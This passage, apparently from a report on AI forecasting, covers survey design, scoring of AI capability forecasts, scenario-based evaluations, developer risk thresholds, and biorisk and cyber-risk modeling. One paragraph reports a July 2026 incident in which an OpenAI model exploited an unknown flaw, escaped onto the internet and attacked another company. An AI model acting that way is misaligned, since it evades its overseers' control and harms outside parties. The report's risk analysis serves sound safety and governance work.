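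A condition also gives respondents information about what might have caused it. Rapid progress is less likely if there is a major war, for example, so someone told to assume rapid progress should also think war less likely. Suppose an expert believes that AI has no effect on growth. Growth will be 2.5% in peace and 0.5% in a war, which has a 20% chance. Rapid progress is impossible in a war and has a 25% chance in peace. The expert's coherent forecasts are then

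growth if progress is rapid = 2.5%

growth if it is not = (0.2 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 2.5%) / 0.8 = 2.0%.

A reader might think the half-point difference was the expert's estimate of AI's effect, but it comes entirely from war.

The same problem affects the survey's estimate of jobs lost to AI. Economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The researchers multiplied the difference by about 270 million adults to get 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million lost jobs. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two futures differ in more than AI capabilities, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

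For the policy questions, they told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. A similar instruction for the scenarios would have brought the answers closer to estimates of AI's effect. But it would also have made the coherence check invalid, because the unconditional forecast has to include the chance of war.

### Forecasts that can't be scored

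An imagined panel will choose among the three scenarios at the end of 2030. Its most common choice will count as the scenario that occurred, and forecasts for the other two will have no outcome to compare with. If economists' average probabilities are right, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the rapid scenario, which matter most to governments preparing for upheaval. Even if 40% of the panel chose "moderate" and 39% "rapid", only the moderate forecasts could be scored.

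Scoring also gives respondents little reason to think hard about unlikely scenarios. If a forecast counts only when its scenario occurs, an error in a scenario the respondent considers 10% likely lowers their expected score by a tenth as much as the same error in an unconditional forecast. An honest answer still has the best expected score, but a careless one lowers it only slightly. This survey did not reward accuracy. Experts received $100 an hour and could win prizes for the best written explanations.

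Even if rapid progress occurs, there will be only one US growth figure to check the forecasts against. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth to 2030 were 1.0% and 4.0% unconditionally, and 1.2% and 5.5% in the rapid scenario. Any result from 1.2% to 4.0% would fall within both ranges.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn over time whose predictions are most accurate. It can do this for the unconditional forecasts and, if it convenes the panel, for the scenario probabilities. It could learn more about conditional forecasting by asking about many conditions that resolve within months, since some would occur. But skill at such forecasts may not carry over to a world with far more capable AI.

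### When the extra questions are worth asking

The scenarios made the survey much longer. For five of the 15 measures, respondents gave eight numbers for each year, and for the rest they gave four. That is about 160 numbers, compared with 50 if the researchers had asked only for unconditional forecasts. The whole survey took eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts. Of these, 147 finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. Only two of the economists came from the group the researchers had recruited as well-known, though an eight-hour survey might have attracted few such people even without scenarios.

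The extra questions are most useful to someone who has to plan for a particular scenario. A labor ministry planning for rapid progress needs to know that, in that scenario, economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 is 55% and their median 10th percentile is 45.5%. The unconditional forecast doesn't show this possibility because economists think rapid progress is unlikely. Conditional questions also help researchers learn why experts disagree, as the test of Cunningham's claim shows.

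Conditional forecasts are less useful for improving a single overall forecast. For growth in 2030, 95% of the economists' variance would remain, on average, after they learned which scenario had occurred. The standard deviation would fall only from 1.49 to about 1.46 points. The institute's earlier work with skeptics and worried experts also suggests that the gains would be small. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that one of the best questions in that project would close about 5% of the gap between the two sides' forecasts of an AI catastrophe (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points) when the question resolves in 2030.

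A shorter survey may be enough. In February 2026, LEAP gave its experts a version with only three of the economic measures. Its economists' median for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario was 3.0%, close to the longer survey's 3.3%, and both groups gave 55% for participation in 2050. An organizer could start with two or three measures and collect the unconditional forecasts before showing the scenarios. The organizer could then use the online form to calculate the average implied by each respondent's scenario forecasts and ask about any large difference from the unconditional forecast. Giving each respondent one randomly chosen scenario would save more time, but the organizer could no longer check whether any individual's answers were coherent.

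## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

Question wording, question order and the use of scenarios can all change a forecast, but only the outcome can show which version was closer. Many forecasts made about AI since 2022 can now be checked. Most of those about capability were too low or too late, though some were close and a few were too high.

### Forecasts of test scores

The oldest of these forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction. Its 169 participants also answered shorter-term questions between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Three of the AI questions were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions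 in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
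|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. But better language models raised all the scores together, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

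Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. It recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and asked what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that worked on the analysis, published the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
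| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human baseline = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The higher starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The organizers updated their reference figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents probably worked from the earlier, lower figures.

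The revenue forecasts had the largest proportional error, partly because the starting figure was months out of date. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from there would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error.

AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels, so these medians have a Brier score of

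(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²)/3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

LEAP's experts were much too cautious about programming. In the survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

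A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. When the survey opened, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The median forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, three more than forecast. This is still a large miss, but with so few problems, one new model or one easier set of problems can change the score a lot.

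Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews other LEAP forecasts. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
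| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd reports a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro and the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33%, but with only 15 problems, that is a difference of three correct answers. The time horizon forecasts are harder to score because, as the institute notes, METR published a new measurement on May 8, 2026, while panelists were still answering the survey LEAP had opened on April 20. Those who answered later could have seen that the record was already far above the 1.5 hours in the question. A fair scoring would separate answers given before May 8 from those given after.

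### Who was answering

Differences between these surveys are weak evidence about question formats, because different people answered them. AI Digest's median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, who answered months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Both surveys named a date and asked for a score, so the question format can't explain the gap between these forecasts. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, which suggests the group was unusually open to fast progress. But respondents who gave later dates for this did slightly better than the others, according to Epoch AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

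Some of the errors came from how people extended trends. Todd admits failing to appreciate that, when scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a two-point rise and expects another two points will forecast far too low. AI Digest's respondents made a related mistake about Cybench. Epoch AI read their reasons and found that some had called the test hard without extending the trend in its past scores, while others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests.

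Comparing forecasts with simple rules helps show whether the forecasters added anything. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast and may have beaten the no-change rule, but did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

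### The 27-year forecast for a great mathematical problem

AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance was 2050, later than for any of the other 38 tasks. In the December 2024 survey, that date was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

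The 2023 respondents forecast that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, which was also far too late. They were closer on some practical tasks. They gave a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model (adapt it by further training) without help by 2028. RE-Bench includes a task of this kind, and by the end of 2025 AI was above the human baseline on the test as a whole.

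The definition of success makes the mathematics forecast look slightly worse. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task that a lab finished in September 2026 could therefore have become feasible some months earlier.

Still, a 50% date of 2050 leaves room for an early success. Suppose the chance that AI has not yet solved such a problem halves every 27 years. The chance of success within three years is then

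1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

A single event that forecasters gave a 7% chance is surprising when it happens, but it does not prove that they were badly calibrated. Checking only the milestones AI has already reached also biases the review towards forecasts that were too late, because a forecast that was too early can't be identified until its date has passed. A fair review would choose one date and score all 39 tasks, including those AI still can't do.

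The December 2024 survey may also have missed the people with the most relevant knowledge. According to Portfolio, the survey's organizers think researchers at the leading AI companies were underrepresented because the sample came from academic venues where those companies now publish less.

Forecasts of the same event with different deadlines can produce very different scores. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in LEAP's first round gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. One person could have held both beliefs without contradiction. The difference in scores comes largely from the 12 extra years and the looser condition, so it doesn't show who understood AI better.

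### Would the earlier-leaning format have won?

Fixed-probabilities questions produce earlier dates than fixed-years questions, so their forecasts are closer when AI reaches a milestone ahead of both. For the mathematics question, the published forecast of 27 years combines answers to both forms. If those answers differed by a factor of two, as they did for machines that can do every task, they would have been roughly 19 and 38 years. AI took three years, so even the fixed-probabilities answer would have been 16 years too late.

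Being closer in this way is not the same as being a better format. Bias is a general lean toward early or late dates, or toward high or low probabilities. Skill includes telling which events are more likely than others. The Brier score mixes the two, and a little algebra separates them:

Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of (forecast − outcome)

The squared term is the part of the error that comes from the forecasts' overall bias. The variance is the part that would remain after shifting every forecast by the same amount to remove that bias.

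Suppose the same experts answer questions about three events in both formats, and an analyst works out the implied probability that each event happens by the end of 2026. The probabilities are invented, with one format leaning early and the other leaning late:

| | Early-leaning format | Late-leaning format |
|---|---|---|
| Event A | 60% | 40% |
| Event B | 60% | 30% |
| Event C | 45% | 5% |
| **Brier score if A and B happen** | **0.17** | **0.28** |
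| Part due to lean | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Remainder | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| **Brier score if only A happens** | **0.24** | **0.15** |
| Part due to lean | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Remainder | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The early-leaning format scores much better than the late-leaning one if progress is fast and both A and B happen, but worse if B is delayed, even though the forecasts and the experts' knowledge are the same in both cases. On the remainder, the late-leaning format scores better both times, because its answers separate C more clearly from the events that happened.

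An organizer who saw only the fast outcome might switch to the early-leaning format and lose this information. Keeping the late-leaning format and raising its probabilities would be better. However, the correction in the table uses the outcomes, so the remainder is not a valid forecasting score. A fair test would estimate the lean from one set of questions and apply the correction to another.

Adding more AI questions helps less than it seems, because their outcomes depend on the same pace of progress. Suppose a survey has 39 milestones and the forecast errors for any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the overall lean, they carry about as much information as

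39/(1 + 38 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent milestones. A format could win on all 39 and still owe its victory to one fast period.

Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A format that led people to expect faster progress would have made these forecasts even less accurate.

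The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, although the experts in the two fields were mostly different people. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so accuracy on these questions gives little help in choosing between forecasts of extinction.

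Todd finds company leaders' forecasts, by contrast, slightly too optimistic about AI. He suggests that when leaders predict something within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. This correction works only as long as the leaders' bias stays about the same size.

### Grading a story

A scenario seldom includes a probability for each of its claims, so a grader can't simply calculate a Brier score. Treating every sentence as a forecast made with 100% confidence would be unfair to authors who never claimed to be certain.

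Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) filled their scenario, *AI 2027*, with dates and numbers, which made it easier to grade. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* by calculating a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI had actually reached that figure by October, about six months after publication, so the pace was roughly 2/6, or one third.

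The overall grade depends on how the grader combines these numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions by category, which put the actual pace of events at 58% to 66% of the story's pace, and gave about 65% as their headline figure. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figure, but how much weight a topic with many predictions deserves depends on whether those predictions are distinct.

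They also had to decide what the scenario had predicted, because its chart of coding time horizons contained an error. The pace was 0.66 relative to the published curve and 1.04 relative to a central path from the model behind the chart. The published curve is the fairer test of the document, while the model's path is a better test of the reasoning behind it.

A forecast's grade also depends on how the error is measured. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. A grader could describe this as a modest-sounding error of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, or say that only about a fifth of the predicted gain took place. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the prediction of how much AI would boost research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the boost at the starting date.

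Grading claims without numbers takes even more judgment. The scenario described agents in 2025 that would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack and make large changes to code on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this broadly right because people were using agents more autonomously, though not especially through chat programs. They rated most of the claims without numbers as on pace. Someone outside the project might have been stricter, and it would help to have several independent people grade the text without knowing one another's marks. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives an outside view, but it takes its figure of about two thirds of the expected pace from Lifland and Kokotajlo. It adds examples of agents succeeding at coding while doing poorly with shoppers, which fits the scenario's prediction of uneven success.

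The grade also changed with the date. The authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up its own development in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasting model they published in August had given less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November.

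Progress can be slower than a scenario predicted on test scores and company valuations but faster on automated research. Averaging these results would hide the one that matters most to a particular reader.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median often falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 a 20% chance, and each later year less than 20%. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70% chance that the event comes later. That person should expect reality to run behind a story set in 2027, so a pace below 1 does not by itself mean the forecast failed. Todd makes the same allowance and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

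That praise needs to be checked against a baseline, such as a scenario that simply extended the trends of April 2025, which might have done as well on the test scores and revenue. If the graders gave both scenarios a pace for the same list of predictions, readers could see what the original's detailed reasoning had added. Even then, one fast period would favor whichever scenario had assumed faster progress. Graders would also need to grade the links between events separately, since a scenario can get many numbers right and still be wrong about what caused them.

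### The comparison still missing

AI Impacts has collected much of the data for a fair test of the two date formats. It randomly assigned respondents to estimate either the probability of reaching a milestone by fixed years or the years by which it would reach fixed probabilities, and AI has since reached some of the milestones. About 250 people forecast each task in 2023, or roughly 125 in each format. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, and none of the reviews published in 2025 and 2026 scores the two formats separately.

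Fixed-years answers from 2023 can't be scored directly until 2033, because the nearest date in the questions was ten years away. An analyst could use the fitted curves to estimate what those respondents would have said about 2026, but a poor score might then come from errors in the curves. The 2016 survey is more useful because its ten-year forecasts were for 2026. Independent judges who hadn't seen the forecasts could decide which of its tasks were feasible by then, and the analyst could compare the question formats across all the tasks.

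The data needed to tell whether scenarios improve forecasts are missing. AI Digest and LEAP did not randomly assign respondents to prepare with or without scenarios before the forecasts scored here, and *AI 2027* had no comparison group of similar experts answering direct questions. A randomized experiment on scenarios should ask about events from several fields, including some where progress has recently been slower than people expected. A format that merely leads experts to expect faster progress would then make their forecasts more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

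## Deriving AI evaluation tasks from scenarios

An official who hears that AI models will probably score 90% on a test next year still has to find out what a model with that score could do. The answer is often unclear, because researchers tend to build capability evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do on chosen tasks) from problems that are easy to collect and grade. They could instead start from a scenario and work back to a task:

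1. Describe an outcome that would change a decision, and name the decision.
2. Break the path to that outcome into steps.
3. Name the capability that each step needs.
4. Find the step that now limits progress.
5. Write a task that tests this capability, and set a pass mark in advance.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, has published a detailed method of this kind and applied it to cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first list kinds of attacker, target and attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they select a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks, or would become much easier with AI. They then divide each scenario into the steps an attacker has to complete.

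How finely to divide a scenario is a matter of judgment. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and for evaluators to match to a test. But a list of narrow steps leaves out routes that an expert would account for when judging the whole attack. Murray and colleagues generally stop dividing when an expert can estimate each step, and they omit steps that an attacker could skip.

The limiting step is the one where attempts most often fail. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project, SaferAI compares steps by their surprisal, a measure of how surprising success would be. If pᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds once the earlier steps have, its share of the total surprisal is

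ln pᵢ / (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A step that always succeeds has a share of zero.

### AI taking over most AI research

Suppose a government plans to require an outside review before a developer lets AI do most of the research for its next model. The government needs to know when AI is close to being able to do that much of the research. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues think governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems automate more than half of AI research or complete several-week software projects on their own.

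"More than half" could refer to projects that AI completes from start to finish or to hours of work. The table uses the first meaning and divides a project into five steps. The chances of success are invented.

| Step | Capability it needs | Chance of success | Share of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Judging which ideas are worth the computing cost | 30% | 44% |
| Design an experiment | Isolating a cause and making fair comparisons | 60% | 19% |
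| Write the code | Programming in a large existing system | 90% | 4% |
| Run the experiment | Noticing and repairing faults over several days | 80% | 8% |
| Interpret the results | Telling a real effect from noise or a mistake | 50% | 25% |

An AI agent would complete all five steps in 6.5% of projects. Perfect coding would raise this only to 7.2%, while doubling the success rate for choosing questions would raise it to 13%. The government would therefore learn much more from a test of research judgment than from another coding test.

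The limiting step changes as models improve. If agents chose good questions 80% of the time, interpreting results would become the biggest obstacle. SaferAI found such a shift in its model of a ransomware attack on a small business. Gaining higher access rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the best AI of late 2025. Evaluators therefore need to look for the limiting step again with each generation of models.

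The limiting step also depends on how the evaluators defined the outcome. Suppose that choosing questions takes 10% of researchers' time and that AI can do everything else. AI can then do 90% of the research, measured in hours, but research can speed up at most tenfold (1/0.10) because people still choose every question. A government concerned about hours of work should therefore test AI on the steps that take the most time, even if AI is still poor at choosing questions.

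Evaluators should replace the invented probabilities with real data where possible. In OpenAI's own research, for example, agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that serve models. An evaluator who knew this might divide "write the code" into several steps.

To test how well an AI agent chooses research questions, evaluators could collect 20 research problems that a developer worked on after the cutoff date of the model's training data. For each problem, the agent and five experienced researchers would each read the earlier results and choose three experiments within a fixed computing budget. Engineers would run all the experiments. The agent would win a problem if its best result was at least as good as the median researcher's, and it would pass the test if it won at least ten problems.

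*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what else a designer should specify, including the model's exact version, tools and computing limits. It also distinguishes the criterion (here, good research judgment) from the metric (here, the number of wins). An agent could win by choosing safe experiments with small gains, so the metric might miss part of the criterion.

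Even with a clear pass mark, luck affects the result. An agent that wins 35% of such problems in the long run would pass the 20-problem test 12% of the time, one that wins 50% would pass 59% of the time, and one that wins 65% would pass 95% of the time. If the government thinks a missed warning is worse than a false alarm, it should set the mark below ten. The test would also be expensive, since the agent and the five researchers could choose up to 360 different experiments.

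### Why start from a scenario

The main reason to accept this drawback is that the score would affect a decision, whereas few people could name a decision that depends on whether a model gets 85% or 90% on a set of competition problems. The government would require the review if an agent passed; otherwise, developers could continue without one until the next test.

Once evaluators have written down the steps of a scenario, they can also see which steps have no test and which capabilities might be harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Murray and colleagues think evaluators can use risk models to direct effort to the steps where a new evaluation would reduce uncertainty the most, which applies the concept of value of information to tests.

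*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance broadly agreed that evaluators should tailor benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to specific risk scenarios. This is only weak evidence that the approach works better, because people who attend a workshop on risk modeling probably favor scenarios already.

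Scenarios also make it harder to choose tasks merely because they are easy to grade, though SaferAI's project shows how difficult this is to avoid. After building its nine scenarios, the team reviewed more than 20 existing cybersecurity benchmarks to find test scores it could use. It wanted benchmarks that current models had not mastered and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty, and it excluded any that needed another AI system to do the grading. It chose two benchmarks for all nine scenarios, and SaferAI acknowledges that they do not always match the scenarios' steps. The steps without a matching benchmark showed which tests still had to be written.

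### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers already use scenarios to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each area, OpenAI maintains a threat model that identifies the risks of severe harm, and it sets measurable capability thresholds. It promises not to deploy models that cross a threshold until it has built sufficient safeguards.

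According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, but it could leave a serious scenario without a threshold because nobody has a good test for it.

One OpenAI threshold is crossed if a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This wording specifies the actor, the outcome and the baseline, but not how much help counts as meaningful. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI objects that people can interpret such thresholds differently and that companies can easily revise them when they become inconvenient.

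In July 2026, outside experts could not tell whether an OpenAI model had crossed a risk threshold, even though it had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if the incident did not count as "Critical", the higher level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also raises the possibility that "Critical" requires a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control over an operating system. With a published pass mark, experts could have determined whether the incident met the "Critical" threshold.

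The threshold influenced what OpenAI did next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company wrote that this evidence and the July incident had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. In another 2026 statement, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. This is a cautious standard because the company responds to possible danger without waiting for proof.

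Anthropic has moved away from a fixed list of thresholds and responses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It changed the policy substantially in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July 8. Its main part covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and an appendix has notes on the old levels. Since April, according to Anthropic's log of changes, a trust that helps oversee the company has had the authority to request outside review of the Risk Reports.

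A risk report can cover the whole path to harm, including who might misuse a model and how well the safeguards work, but a fixed threshold is easier for outsiders to check. Ideally a developer would publish both and explain in the report why it chose that threshold.

Murray and colleagues note that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk. US aviation regulators, by contrast, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Lawmakers have also started to define AI risk by its outcomes. Jackson and colleagues note that a California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To use such a definition, a developer needs a way to estimate expected harm from a test score.

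### A biological-risk forecast that models overtook

Experts can make this connection by giving conditional forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then considered 13 scenarios, in each of which language models had reached a certain capability by early 2026.

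One scenario assumed that a model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test on troubleshooting lab work. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% without any assumption and 1.5% in this scenario. Several other capabilities had effects of similar size.

The experts also considered safeguards. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a difficult piece of laboratory work. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. A government could therefore use the study both to choose a threshold and to decide what to do after a model reached it.

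Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who timed safeguards to the experts' dates would have had them ready at least five years late, but could have responded on time by relying on the test itself.

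The risk itself may not have risen to 1.5%. A forecaster who expects a score only after 2030 may imagine that a model with that score will have many other abilities too. A model that reaches the score earlier may lack them. After o3 reached the score, the institute surveyed a different group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was still 0.3%. The two surveys used different groups and definitions, so comparing them is not a direct test, but the results don't suggest that forecasters had raised their estimate to 1.5%.

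The institute ran the later survey alongside a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting basic laboratory tasks. A random group could use the internet and the language models of mid-2025, while the others could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with the median forecasts:

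| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so AI could still have a modest benefit. But the forecast of 27% looks far too high. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, had an even higher median forecast of 40%.

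A model matched experts on a written test sooner than forecasters had expected, but they overestimated how much models would help novices with laboratory work. The written test measured knowledge, while a lack of practical skill may have limited the novices. A laboratory trial comes closer to the step that matters, though it takes much longer and costs more.

After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median outbreak risk slightly, to 0.2%. They also said how future trials would change their forecasts. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median risk would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Evaluators can use these answers to interpret the next trial, but the forecasters expected a success rate of only 11% even in 2030.

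### From benchmark scores to estimates of damage

SaferAI has tried to link benchmark scores to harm from cyberattacks. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of an attack on a large company, the creation of working malware. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

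The experts' estimates rose to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them because they had misunderstood the question. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimate each time, which is an order effect.

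Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated exercises would help only a little. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap". They conclude that more exercises of the same kind would not close it, and recommend tests that resemble the real task more closely.

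In a larger project, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack. For each one, they estimated

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

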